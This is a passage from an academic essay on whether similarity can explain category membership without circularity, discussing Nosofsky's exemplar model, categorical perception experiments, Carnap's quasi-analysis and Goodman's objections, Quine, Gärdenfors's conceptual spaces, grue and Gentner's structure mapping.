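where the subscripts mark the two dimensions and the feature weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Their similarity is exp(−c × d), which is 1 when the distance is zero and shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The number c controls how fast it shrinks. The probability that someone puts i in category A is its summed similarity to the exemplars of A, divided by its summed similarity to all the exemplars.

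Suppose a child remembers one bird, a robin, and one mammal, a fur seal, and now meets a penguin. The first dimension is body covering, from 0 for feathers to 2 for fur, and the second is flight, from 0 for none to 2 for skilled. The penguin is at (0, 0), the robin at (0, 2) and the seal at (2, 0). With c = 1, the results are as follows.

| Weight on covering | Weight on flight | Distance to robin | Distance to seal | Probability of "bird" |
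|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The animals have the same coordinates in all three rows, so whether the penguin is more similar to the robin or to the seal depends entirely on the weights. Whether an explanation based on this similarity is circular therefore depends on where the weights come from.

Researchers often choose the weights that best fit people's answers. Suppose children call the penguin a bird 83 per cent of the time. We set the weight on covering at 0.9, the model gives 0.83, and we conclude that they call it a bird because they attend to feathers. But if they had called it a bird only 17 per cent of the time, we would have set the weight at 0.1 and concluded that they attend to flight. With c fixed at 1, some choice of weights will match any figure between 12 and 88 per cent, and a larger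 c extends the range as far as we like. This is an evidential circle, because our only evidence for what the children attend to is the answer we wanted to explain.

The fit is less trivial when the same weights have to account for many answers. A hen has feathers and flies a little, so we might put it at (0, 1). With the weights we fitted to the penguin, the probability that a child calls the hen a bird is 0.86. If children were evenly divided about hens, the model would be wrong, at least with those weights. Fitting a few numbers to a large set of answers can therefore reveal a real pattern in them, but it doesn't explain why covering counts for more than flight.

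Nosofsky reduced how much he had to fit by taking the coordinates from a different task. In a 1986 study he used semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Participants first learned a separate response for each figure. They tended to confuse figures that looked alike, so he could work out from their mistakes how far apart to place the figures. He then used these coordinates to account for how the same people sorted the figures into categories. The coordinates are weakly independent of those categories, since people can mistake one figure for another without knowing the categories. But he still estimated the weights and c from the categorization answers, and the weights determined the result in the penguin example.

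A researcher could also predict the weights in advance. Nosofsky suggested that people learn to distribute their attention in whatever way gives the most correct answers, and the weights he estimated were often close to that ideal. The researcher can calculate the ideal weights without the participants' answers, which removes the evidential circle, but she needs to know which answers are correct. In the example, covering deserves more weight than flight if penguins count as birds, and less if they count as mammals. The father chose feathers in this way. This explains well how a child who gets corrections comes to classify animals as her father does, but it cannot explain how anyone arrived at the category without a teacher. The exemplars have the same limitation, since the child remembers the robin as a bird from the start.

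### What people see after learning a category

The weights in Nosofsky's model could change without changing how anything looks. A child might learn to disregard flight when deciding what is a bird, yet see the animals just as she did before. Research on categorical perception suggests that categories can also affect perception itself. Goldstone and Hendrickson report in *Categorical perception* that people in experiments are better at telling two things apart if the things belong to different categories, even when the physical difference is no greater. The sounds "da" and "ta", for example, differ in how soon the voice starts after the release of air. Artificial sounds can vary this delay continuously, but listeners hear only the two syllables. Such boundaries may be largely innate, though, so they don't show whether learning a category has the same effect.

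Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, tested whether learning new categories changes how well people tell things apart. In four experiments, participants learned to sort figures under one of four schemes and then judged whether pairs of figures were the same or different. In one experiment, the figures were squares that varied in size and brightness, only one of which determined the category. Participants became more sensitive to differences in that dimension than people who had done no sorting, particularly near the category boundary. Goldstone's measure of sensitivity separates the ability to detect a difference from a general readiness to answer "different".

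He found much less evidence that members of the same category became harder to tell apart. This happened in one case, with dimensions that people can easily attend to separately, such as size and brightness, but never on the dimension that the category depended on.

Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, found the opposite pattern using ratings of similarity. Participants saw drawings of imaginary microorganisms called Gexes and Zofs, which differed in the length of their hairs and the shape of their heads. Neighbouring values were equally easy to tell apart, whether or not the category boundary fell between them. Eight participants learned the categories and eight did not. The learners began at about the level of guessing, and all of them went on to sort a block of 32 drawings with at most one mistake. Afterwards, they rated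 members of the same category as more similar than the untrained participants did, but did not rate a Gex and a Zof as less similar. The researchers call this compression without expansion, and they found it again in two further experiments, one of which used pictures of real objects.

These groups were small, and other results are mixed. Livingston and colleagues cite one study that found only compression and another, using photographs of identical twins, that found both effects. They also tried to replicate a 1965 experiment in which four people had learned to sort circles by the angle of a wedge cut out of them, but none of their six participants learned the distinction well enough. They suspect that the original four recognised individual slides by specks and scratches, because the 1965 experiment showed the same four slides repeatedly, whereas theirs used many copies of each.

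Ratings are also harder to interpret than tests of discrimination. After training, two Gexes now share a name, and a participant may rate them as more similar for that reason without seeing them any differently. Names could also help with a same-different task, but mainly when the two figures have different names. They wouldn't explain why Goldstone's participants also became more sensitive to differences within a category, so his results are better evidence of a change in perception than ratings are.

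In these studies, learning categories changed how similar people found things, as Murphy and Medin would expect. But the untrained participants' ratings give Murphy and Medin's opponents a weakly independent criterion of similarity, since people who had never heard of Gexes cannot have rated two drawings as similar because both were Gexes. The drawings within each category were also more alike from the start, because Gexes had shorter hairs than Zofs. That initial similarity may help explain how people learned the categories, while the additional similarity that learners reported resulted from learning them. The two are much harder to separate for penguins and robins, because nearly every adult already knows that both are birds, so few could serve as untrained controls.

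### The coin and the pizza

In 1989 Lance Rips showed that people can find a thing more similar to one category and yet put it in another, so being similar to the members of a category does not simply mean belonging to it. He asked participants to imagine an object three inches across. They judged it to be more similar to a quarter, the American coin, than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza. Pizzas vary a great deal in size, while quarters are all the same size.

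Rips used this result against the theory that a thing belongs to a category if it is similar enough to known members. It also helps defend similarity against at least the definitional form of the circularity charge, because his participants evidently had some idea of likeness in size that didn't depend on which category they chose.

A defender of the theory might reply that we should measure the distance to each category relative to how much its members vary. A quarter is about an inch across, so the object differs from it by two inches. Suppose the pizzas we know average twelve inches and typically differ from that average by three, while quarters typically differ from theirs by a hundredth of an inch. The object is then three typical deviations from the average pizza and two hundred from the average quarter, so it is closer to the pizzas by this measure. But we cannot work out how much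 pizzas vary unless we know which things are pizzas. This is a problem for someone who wants to explain by similarity why pizzas form a category in the first place, though not for someone asking only why this new object counts as a pizza, since we measured the variation using pizzas we already knew.

People may also classify in more than one way. In 1994 Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated Rips's study and found that judgements of similarity and category diverged only when participants had to think aloud while deciding and the description gave little more than the object's size. When participants didn't have to think aloud, or when the description included a typical feature of quarters such as a silver colour, their choice of category followed their judgements of similarity. Smith and Sloman concluded that people sometimes apply a rule, for instance that a quarter cannot be three inches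 wide, and at other times go by similarity. If they are right, Rips's result shows that classification doesn't depend on similarity alone, though similarity still plays a substantial part.

Other evidence suggests that categories can override appearances. Medin and colleagues cite studies in which children as young as four inferred a thing's other properties from what they knew about its category rather than how it looked. But they point out that these researchers, like Rips, were talking about physical similarity. If less visible likenesses count too, the evidence no longer shows that similarity is irrelevant. Rips had anticipated this reply and thought it would ruin the theory, because without a limit on what counts as a likeness, anything could be similar to anything.

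### Whether comparing things settles the respects

Medin helped to raise the objection that similarity is too flexible to explain categories, and eight years later he helped to answer it. He and his colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but argue that it varies in orderly ways, because comparing two particular things largely determines the respects in which we compare them.

In one experiment, students described the similarities and differences between two drawings. Some drawings were ambiguous, including one that could be seen as having three prongs or four, depending on whether a protrusion at its edge was taken as a prong or as part of the base. Students tended to describe it as having three prongs when the figure beside it clearly had three, and four when that figure had four. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing agreed with the figure beside it and 4.86 conflicted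 with it.

In another experiment, students rated the similarity of words on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave black and white a 2.2 when they saw that pair alone. When they compared black with white and red together, the rating for black and white rose to 4.0, while the rating for black and red rose only from 4.2 to 4.9. The researchers suggest that seeing two opposites alone draws attention to the one dimension on which they differ, and that adding red makes it easier to notice what black and white have in common, such as a lack of hue.

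When people were informally asked to list the properties of candy bars, nobody mentioned that you can buy them at the cinema. Yet this was the most common answer when people were asked what candy bars have in common with popcorn. Medin and colleagues conclude that people find or even construct the relevant features while matching up the two things. Structural theories of similarity describe this process in more detail.

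They also answer Goodman's claim that "similar" becomes superfluous once we name the respects. There are usually several respects, and listing them doesn't specify how they combine. The evidence they cite favours multiplying the similarities on each dimension over adding them. Nosofsky's formula multiplies them, because exp(−c(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)) equals exp(−cw₁d₁) × exp(−cw₂d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the differences on each dimension. If two things score 0.9 on one dimension and 0.1 on the other, their overall similarity is 0.09, whereas the average of the scores is 0.5. A single bad mismatch can therefore outweigh a good match elsewhere. This is a substantive claim about how people judge things, and replacing "similar" with a list of shared properties would not produce it. How the weights are set still needs to be explained.

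In the experiment with the prongs, comparison seems to provide suitable respects without help from a category, since the students were looking at unfamiliar shapes and nobody had told them to sort anything. But the researchers had chosen which shapes to put side by side, and that choice affects which respects stand out. Next to a robin, a penguin's feathers and beak stand out, and next to a seal, its swimming and its diet of fish. The comparison with the robin does bring out suitable respects for explaining why a penguin is a bird, but the father chose the robin over the seal because he knew the robin was a bird. His explanation therefore already relied on his knowledge of the category.

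Medin and colleagues report a case in which the effect of comparison is easier to separate from that of the category. People judged Doberman pinschers to be more like raccoons than like sharks. Yet others thought a Doberman more likely to belong with a boar, a lion and a shark than with a boar, a lion and a raccoon. Seeing the boar, lion and shark together apparently made ferocity important. No familiar category contains these three animals but leaves out raccoons, so people must have worked out the relevant respect in which they were similar from the examples in front of them. But they were still relying on somebody's decision to group those animals. The researchers say that whether comparison plays a key role in categorization remains an open question. They also concede that, to the extent that goals and theories fix similarity, the goals and theories provide the explanation.

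In *The role of similarity in categorization*, Goldstone (1994) grants that the objections to similarity have merit, but argues that it is constrained enough to give at least a partial account of many categories. *Mainstream and avant-garde similarity* (Goldstone, 1995) helps to show where such an account is most likely to succeed. Goldstone reviews evidence that judgements of similarity are flexible in some situations and stable in others, and suggests that both are useful. If we know a lot about two things, we can adjust the respects in which we compare them to suit the inference we want to make. We need a fairly constant similarity when we lack specific knowledge, because it supports reasonable guesses across many situations. In an example from Medin and colleagues, someone who meets an unfamiliar snake has good reason to be careful if it looks like a rattlesnake.

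On this view, the categories most likely to rest on similarity are those that people form before they know much about the things they are categorising. Kolstad and Baillargeon studied how infants of ten to twelve months who had some experience with particular cups extended what they had learned to other objects. Infants without specific knowledge went by overall similarity, while those who had been shown that a bottom helps to keep things in went by that function. The first group could not plausibly have found the cups alike because they already classed them as containers. Something else, present before they learned the category, must have made some differences between cups count for more than others.

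## Taking similarity as prior to categories

If infants can find cups alike before they class them as containers, people may have a sense of similarity before they have categories, and may build their categories from it. Several philosophers have tried to work out how, taking similarity as basic rather than explaining it by membership of a shared category. Their theories must derive the categories we actually have from similarity, without using those categories to determine what is similar to what.

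### Carnap's quasi-analysis

The most ambitious attempt is Rudolf Carnap's *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), whose title means "the logical structure of the world". Carnap began with everything a person experiences at one moment, and treated each such total experience as having no parts. He then had to derive colours, sounds and other qualities from these undivided experiences, a task Cohnitz calls the problem of abstraction in *The Unity of Goodman's Thought*. Carnap allowed himself a single relation, which holds between two experiences when the person remembers one as similar to the other.

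He called his method quasi-analysis. It is easier to follow with coloured discs than with experiences.

1. List every pair of things that are similar. Two things are similar if they share at least one property, but the list doesn't mention any properties.
2. Find every group whose members are all similar to one another, and to which we cannot add anything else that is similar to all of them. Carnap called these groups similarity circles.
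3. Treat each circle as a property that its members have and nothing else has.

Suppose disc 1 is red, disc 2 is half red and half blue, disc 3 is blue and disc 4 is yellow. An observer with no words for colours notices only that disc 1 is like disc 2, and disc 2 is like disc 3. The similarity circles (the largest sets whose members are all alike) are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4}. These are the discs with some red, the discs with some blue and the discs with some yellow, so she has recovered the three colour categories from these similarities alone.

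The method often fails, however, as the other rows of this table show.

| Colours of the discs | Similar pairs | Circles | Discs that share each colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red; 2 red and blue; 3 blue; 4 yellow | 1–2, 2–3 | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {4} | red {1, 2}; blue {2, 3}; yellow {4} |
| 1 red and blue; 2 blue and yellow; 3 yellow and red | all | {1, 2, 3} | red {1, 3}; blue {1, 2}; yellow {2, 3} |
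| 1, 2 and 3 red | all | {1, 2, 3} | red {1, 2, 3} |
| 1 blue; 2 and 3 blue and red | all | {1, 2, 3} | blue {1, 2, 3}; red {2, 3} |

The second row is Goodman's example from *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Quasi-analysis misses red, blue and yellow, and produces a property that corresponds to no colour. Goodman called this the difficulty of imperfect community.

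No method that uses only the list of similar pairs can show whether three discs have a colour in common, because three plain red discs give the same list as Goodman's three, which have none.

The last row illustrates what Goodman called the companionship difficulty. Every disc with some red also has some blue, so the red discs never form a circle of their own. This is a serious problem for ordinary categories because they are nested. Every robin is a bird and every bird is an animal. If being an animal is one way of being alike, quasi-analysis yields the class of animals but not the classes of birds or robins.

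### What it takes for quasi-analysis to work

One remedy for imperfect community is to record resemblances among more than two things at a time. In 1983 David Lewis considered a relation that holds among any number of things when they resemble one another and don't "likewise" resemble certain other things. With it, the observer can record that any two of Goodman's discs are alike but that the three are not all alike together, which distinguishes them from three red discs. But to see that the three are not all alike together, she presumably has to notice that discs 1 and 2 resemble each other in a different way than discs 2 and 3 do. She is then already comparing the discs in particular respects, although she has no names for those respects.

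Carnap had noticed both difficulties by 1923, before Goodman wrote about them, and thought that extra assumptions would deal with them. Hannes Leitgeb (2007) and Thomas Mormann (2009) worked out mathematically what those assumptions might be. One of Leitgeb's conditions is that the set of things with one property must never be only part of the set of things with another. This rules out the companionship difficulty, but also prevents us from having both "robin" and "bird" as categories. One of Mormann's conditions is that two things have the same properties if they are similar to exactly the same things. Goodman's discs violate it, because each is similar to all three although no two have the same colours. Mormann proved that when his conditions hold, quasi-analysis finds exactly one suitable set of properties.

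An observer who wants to rely on these results needs to know whether the conditions hold, and she cannot find out from her list. Three red discs satisfy Mormann's condition and Goodman's discs do not, yet she would make the same list for both. If she checks by looking at the colours, her evidence is circular, because she is using the properties she was trying to recover.

Leitgeb's more radical reply is that quasi-analysis goes wrong only if there is already a correct set of properties for it to find. If similarity comes first, and properties are whatever quasi-analysis constructs from it, the method always gives exactly one adequate set. On this view Goodman's discs do have a property in common, and we have no separate facts about colour that could contradict this. The reply is consistent, but it doesn't answer the original question. The child wanted to know why a penguin belongs to a category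 that people already use, and this theory may replace that category with another.

The list also needs explaining, because a blue disc and a yellow disc are alike in being discs, and the observer leaves that pair off only because she is attending to colour. Carnap relied on memory to select the pairs, since his basic relation is remembering one experience as similar to another. Goodman doubted that memory provides a fixed starting point. As Cohnitz recounts, he argued in his 1941 doctoral thesis that nobody can verify that the grass is the same green now as it was a moment ago, because nobody can revive the past moment. He called such a judgement a decree, and thought that we may withdraw it if it conflicts with enough of our other judgements. Someone who remembers a ripe apple as blue, but now sees it as red in the same light, will probably decide that her memory was wrong. Her knowledge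 of apples has then helped to determine which experiences count as similar.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that judgements of similarity are the foundation of knowledge, but Cohnitz argues that Carnap did not think so. Carnap thought we were free to choose the basic elements. Goodman understood this, and built his own system in the opposite direction, constructing experiences from qualities. Quasi-analysis therefore describes one order in which we could define things, but it is not evidence that anybody learned them in that order.

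### Russell's regress

Bertrand Russell raised a different objection to taking similarity as basic in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Suppose we try to do without the property of whiteness by saying that a thing is white if it resembles a certain white patch. Many things resemble that patch, and Russell asked what these resemblances have in common. If they are all cases of one relation, then resemblance is itself a universal, something that many things or pairs of things can share. If they merely resemble one another, we can ask the same question about these new resemblances, and so on without end. Russell concluded that we have to accept at least one universal.

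His opponents are resemblance nominalists, who hold that white things have nothing in common beyond resembling one another. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra, who defended the view in 2002, answers that a penguin and a robin resemble each other simply because of the penguin and the robin. He denies that their resemblance is a third thing, so he doesn't have to say what it shares with other resemblances. This stops the regress if we are willing, as resemblance nominalists are, to leave resemblance itself unexplained.

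The dispute bears more on which things exist than on circularity. If Russell is right, we must accept resemblance as a universal, which makes the theory less economical. But resemblance is not the category of birds, so we could still use it to explain that category without circularity.

### Quine's innate spacing of qualities

Quine also failed to define similarity, but he thought we could study it without a definition. He regarded similarity and kind as practically one notion. He considered defining a kind by a paradigm, which is a central example, and a foil, which only just fails to belong. The kind would contain everything more similar to the paradigm than the foil is. But this takes similarity for granted, and Quine found no satisfactory way to define it in purely logical terms.

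Quine argued that learning would be impossible without a prior sense of similarity. If we reward an animal for responding to a red circle, it will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The animal must therefore treat some stimuli as closer together than others before the training begins. Otherwise every new stimulus would be as similar to the red circle as any other, and the animal could not form a habit. Since animals do learn, Quine's argument suggests that their sense of similarity cannot come from counting shared properties, as Goodman did.

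This innate spacing of qualities is prior to any category the animal learns, so it can help explain how the animal learns one. It is less clear that the spacing provides a strongly independent criterion, since a disposition to respond in the same way to red and pink things is arguably already a rudimentary classification. But even if it is, the explanation isn't circular, because the animal didn't reach that classification by comparing things. The explanation ends with a fact about the animal's nervous system, which biologists can explain in other ways.

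Quine's own explanation was natural selection. Creatures that expect similar things to behave similarly survive more often if their sense of similarity fits the world, and if that sense is inherited, the versions that fit better spread. This would explain why we expect the next emerald to be green and not grue. A green emerald seems to us more similar to another green emerald than to a blue one, and creatures that grouped green things with blue ones according to the date would have made worse predictions.

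Quine's appeal to natural selection uses induction to explain why induction works, because biologists discovered natural selection by generalising from what they had observed. He anticipated the complaint that this is circular and dismissed it, since he saw philosophy as continuous with science and not as a foundation for it. The circularity is evidential, so his account cannot persuade someone who distrusts all induction, but it may still correctly explain why our sense of similarity is useful.

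Natural selection gives us reason to trust our innate sense of similarity only about things that affected our ancestors' survival. Quine noticed that colour is very prominent in this innate sense but has little importance in physics. He thought that we revise our standards of similarity as we learn more. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists consider it more similar to the kangaroo because the two are more closely related. Eventually a science may not need a general notion of similarity, as when chemists describe exactly which molecules two substances contain. Quine took this as a sign that a branch of science is mature.

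On this account, similarity explains how classification begins, but not all the categories people end up with. A child may first group robins with sparrows because they look alike. But if biologists count penguins as birds because of their ancestry, the child's innate spacing of qualities doesn't explain why that classification is correct. The scientific standard of similarity can't explain it either, since biologists adopted that standard because of what they had learned about ancestry.

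### Conceptual spaces

Quine said little about what an innate spacing of qualities is like. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors gave it a geometrical form in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). A conceptual space is a similarity space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, saturation and brightness. Nothing can have a hue without also having some brightness, and Gärdenfors calls a group of dimensions that are inseparable in this way a domain. Each possible colour is a point in the colour domain, and the closer two points are, the more similar the colours.

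In his theory, a property is a region of a domain, so being red is a region of the colour domain. He proposes that natural properties are convex regions. A region is convex if every point between two of its points also belongs to it. If two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too. A concept such as "bird" involves regions in several domains, including shape and colour, as well as how prominent each domain is and how the regions are correlated.

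Gärdenfors also suggests how people might divide a space into such regions. Each category has a prototype, its most typical case, and people put each new thing in the category whose prototype is nearest. The resulting regions, called Voronoi cells, are convex if distance is ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose we number a range of hues from 0 to 100, with prototypes for red at 10, orange at 30 and yellow at 60. The boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring prototypes, at 20 and 45. A tile at 46 is yellow because it is 14 units from the yellow prototype and 16 from the orange one. Each category is an unbroken stretch of the scale and therefore convex.

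In this example, a tile at 44 is orange and a tile at 46 is yellow, although the tile at 46 is much more similar to the orange tile than to another yellow tile at 70. For Carnap, two things had to share a property to be similar at all. In a conceptual space, two things can be very similar without sharing a category, so we have to define categories by distances from the prototypes, not simply as groups of things that are all close together.

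### Measuring a space without naming a category

A psychologist can map part of a conceptual space without mentioning any category. She shows people pairs of coloured chips and asks how different the two chips in each pair are. Suppose the average ratings are 2 for chips A and B, 3 for B and C, and 5 for A and C. The three chips then fit on a line, with A at 0, B at 2 and C at 5. If the rating for A and C were 4 instead, the chips would form a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 4, and the map would need two dimensions.

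Multidimensional scaling does this with many chips at once. A computer searches for the arrangement of points whose distances best match the ratings. Roger Shepard showed in 1962 that, with enough items, a ranking of the pairs by how different they are is sufficient. Goodman listed Shepard's papers as further reading for *Seven Strictures on Similarity*.

Once she has the map, the psychologist can ask other people to pick the best examples of red, orange and yellow, then use the Voronoi cells to predict how they will name the remaining chips. Her map is weakly independent of those colour categories, provided her raters did not rely on colour names when they compared the chips. If the predictions succeed, she has explained many colour boundaries with only a few prototypes and a measure of distance that she obtained without using the boundaries.

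She did make some decisions, though. She used chips of the same size and material, so colour was the only respect in which they could differ. This is harmless if she wants to explain the category "orange", but it would be circular if she claimed to have discovered colour as a respect. She also had to choose the number of dimensions, since adding one never makes the best fit worse. The decisions are harder with animals. If she asks people to compare robins with penguins, their answers may depend on whether she uses pictures or names, and on their knowledge that both are birds.

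The classification also depends on the scale. Suppose another researcher squares all the numbers in the hue example, so that the prototypes are at 100, 900 and 3,600. The hues are in the same order and the categories are still convex. But the boundary between orange and yellow is now at 2,250, which corresponds to 47.4 on the old scale, so the tile at 46 has become orange. To choose between the scales, we could ask people whether the tile looks more like the orange prototype or the yellow one. They can answer without using either name, but from that answer we already know which category the tile will fall into under the theory. To predict how people classify the tile, rather than just choose the scale that fits an answer we have already observed, we need to establish the scale from judgements about other hues.

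Goodman would say that the psychologist has created this measure of similarity more than discovered it. One test is whether the map predicts anything besides more ratings. In *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces*, Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2023) examined inferences in which people conclude that one category has a property because a similar category has it, such as that sparrows have a certain enzyme because robins do. They proposed that the strength of such an inference depends on the distance between the two categories, and all three of their studies supported this. A measure merely invented in the laboratory would be unlikely to predict the strength of these inferences. But the distances they used were between categories, so the studies cannot show whether the distances came before the categories.

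### Choosing the spaces and the prototypes

On Gärdenfors's account, how similar two things are depends on the context, but is exact once we know the context. Decock and Douven, in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, regard this as his answer to Goodman. In each context people use only some of their conceptual spaces, and they may stretch or shrink the distances within them. For example, the pilot compares bags by weight, while the passenger compares them by destination. People also rate the similarity of North Korea to China differently from that of China to North Korea, perhaps because the order changes which spaces they use or how they scale them.

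Decock and Douven compare Gärdenfors's theory with Tversky's contrast model. Tversky's model reduces similarity largely to identity, since two things share a feature when a feature of one is identical to a feature of the other. Philosophers find identity much less troublesome than similarity, which Gärdenfors leaves unreduced. Decock and Douven argue that this is no reason to prefer Tversky's model, because a notion that is useful in a precise scientific theory is respectable whether or not we can reduce it to something else.

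Decock and Douven make a good case that similarity is neither vague nor unscientific, but the choice of spaces may still depend on the category, as the father's choice of feathers did. They note that categorization and judgements of similarity often depend on each other, and they see it as an advantage of Gärdenfors's theory that it can help explain both. But if each depends on the other, we cannot assume that similarity came first.

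A further difficulty is that a prototype is the most typical case of a category, so we seem to need the category to find the prototype. In the hue example, we needed to know that there were three categories and where their centres were before we could draw any boundaries. The Voronoi method can explain why the tile at 46 is yellow, but not why we have a category of yellow things centred on 60.

Douven and Gärdenfors tried to fill this gap in 2019. They argued that creatures with limited minds need categories that are informative but not too numerous or hard to use, and that natural categories are those that strike the best balance. If we can calculate that balance from the shape of the space and the limits of memory, we can find the prototypes without first knowing the categories. However, several divisions may be equally good. Hues form a circle, running from red through yellow, green and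 blue back to red. If they were perfectly evenly spaced, three prototypes a third of the circle apart would work equally well wherever we put the first. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, discuss this worry and report Douven's reply that only a very small proportion of the possible divisions are optimal. A less regular space would narrow the choice further. But if more than one division remains, something besides similarity has to explain why we have the categories we do.

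The theory also works best for qualities we perceive. Gärdenfors admits that functional properties, such as being something to sit on, are a puzzle for it, and Scholz and Vosgerau point out that it is hard to find suitable dimensions for abstract scientific concepts. If being a bird is a matter of ancestry, we cannot map it just by asking people how alike various animals look.

Christopher Gauker objected in 2007 that regions of a similarity space cannot be concepts, because they cannot be parts of judgements. For example, a tile's position in colour space may lie within the regions for red, scarlet and warm colours, so representing the tile at that position is not yet judging that it is red rather than merely warm in colour. Gauker allowed that similarity spaces may describe a way of representing things without concepts. If he is right, a sense of similarity could come before categories,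 as Gärdenfors needs, but something more would be needed to form a category from it.

### Testing convexity

Convexity is supposed to distinguish natural properties from contrived ones, so it matters whether we can test for it independently. José Hernández-Conde argued in 2016 that we have no good reason to expect all categories to be convex. If a category spreads out from a prototype, we should expect everything between the prototype and a member to belong to the category, but not necessarily everything between two other members.

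He also pointed out that Voronoi cells can fail to be convex if we measure distance in another way. The penguin example measured distance as the sum of the differences on each dimension, like the distance a taxi drives on a grid of streets. Suppose we use that distance with equal weights and put one prototype at (0, 0) and another at (8, 4). The point (1, 8) is 9 from the first prototype and 11 from the second, and the point (5, 0) is 5 from the first and 7 from the second, so both belong to the first prototype's category. But their midpoint, (3, 4), is 7 from the first prototype and 5 from the second, so it belongs to the other category.

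Gärdenfors, in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, accepted both points but denied that they refute him. He had predicted that categories are convex, not claimed that they must be, and he thought that the possibility of this prediction being wrong gave his theory most of its empirical content. He added that convexity doesn't depend on prototypes. For example, there is no prototype of length, but "long" and "short" still each cover an unbroken stretch of the scale.

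This is a reasonable defence as long as we decide on the space before we test the prediction. Gärdenfors concedes that his prediction about shapes is not directly testable until he specifies the structure of the shape domain. His answer to another of Hernández-Conde's examples raises a similar problem. Swans are black or white, which seems to leave a gap in the middle of the category. Gärdenfors replies that colour doesn't determine whether something is a swan, and that we would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in all other respects. He is probably right about swans, since European explorers accepted the black ones they found in Australia. But if we could set aside any domain in which a category turned out not to be convex, no evidence would count against his theory. We need a way to tell which domains matter for swans without relying on whether swans form a convex region in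 them.

### Whether convexity rules out grue

Gärdenfors offered convexity as a solution to Goodman's puzzle about grue. Suppose that green runs from 40 to 60 on some scale of hue, that blue runs from 60 to 80, and that the time t is the start of year 10. We add a dimension for the year in which a stone is first examined. A stone with hue 50 first examined in year 0 is grue, and so is a stone with hue 70 first examined in year 12. A stone with hue 65 first examined in year 9 lies on the straight line between them, but it isn't grue, because it is blue and was examined before t. The region for grue is therefore not convex, while the region for green is.

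This works only if we measure hue in the usual way. People who speak in terms of grue and bleen could use a scale that agrees with ours for stones examined before t, but swaps the numbers for green and blue for all other stones. On their scale, every grue stone is between 40 and 60, regardless of when it is examined, and green stones fall into two separate regions. Gärdenfors can reject their scale by appealing to judgements of similarity. People find two green emeralds more alike than a green one and a blue one, regardless of when the emeralds were first examined. These judgements help explain why people use "green" to make predictions, but not why they are right to do so.

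Convexity also excludes too little. Being any colour but black is presumably a convex property, though it hardly seems natural. Gärdenfors accepts such cases because he regards convexity as necessary for naturalness but not sufficient. Scholz and Vosgerau think that fictional kinds such as orcs are more damaging. People can represent orcs as economically as tigers, so orcs are likely to pass any test based only on how minds work. Scholz and Vosgerau conclude that Gärdenfors's theory identifies concepts that are convenient for minds, and that it is a mistake to call these concepts natural. In 2024 Douven proposed a further test for scientific concepts, adapted from Lewis's idea that the laws of nature belong to the system that best describes the world. This test might exclude orcs, but it relies on how well a description fits the world, not only on similarity.

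Gärdenfors himself considered the objection that anyone could choose a space in which her favourite properties count as natural. He answered, much like Quine, that we are not free to choose, because our conceptual spaces have adapted to reality through our successes and failures in dealing with it. According to Scholz and Vosgerau, Scholz argued in 2024 that this merely explains our concepts' success in reasoning by their success in evolution, and that bad reasoning can help a creature survive. Someone who treats every unfamiliar mushroom as poisonous will be wrong about the harmless ones, but may live longer than someone who judges more accurately. If evolutionary success means survival, it is therefore an unreliable sign that our categories fit the world. If it means making correct predictions, then using it to explain why our concepts predict well is circular.

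## Measuring similarity by shared structure or by transformation

Quine and Gärdenfors both started from a sense of similarity that people already have, and then had to explain why it fits the world. Other researchers have tried to calculate similarity from the form of two descriptions, either by looking for relations that both contain or by measuring how much it takes to turn one into the other. If this worked, the result would depend only on the descriptions, not on anyone's sense of likeness or prior categories.

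### Gentner's structure mapping

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed that an analogy carries relations from a familiar domain, the base, to the one we want to understand, the target. In her example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but that doesn't support the comparison.

Her theory distinguishes attributes, which belong to a single thing (such as being yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more things (such as attracting). A higher-order relation holds between whole statements, as when one event causes another. We follow three rules to interpret an analogy.

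1. Pair each object in the base with at most one object in the target, and ignore the objects' attributes.
2. Carry over relations between objects in the base to the objects paired with them.
3. Where there is a choice, prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

Her main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system, with electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the sun. (Physicists no longer think that electrons follow orbits.) We pair the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron.

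| Relation | Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| attracts | sun, planet | nucleus, electron |
| is at a distance from | sun, planet | nucleus, electron |
| is more massive than | sun, planet | nucleus, electron |
| revolves around | planet, sun | electron, nucleus |
| is hotter than | sun, planet | not carried over |

The first four relations depend on one another. The sun and a planet attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/R², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. Each body's acceleration is this force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body accelerates more and orbits the heavier one. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would orbit the planet. Temperature does not appear in these equations, so "hotter than" is not connected to the other relations and we leave it out of the analogy. In the atom the force is F = kq₁q₂/R²,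 with electric charges in place of masses and a different constant. The rest of the system carries over, and halving the distance quadruples either force.

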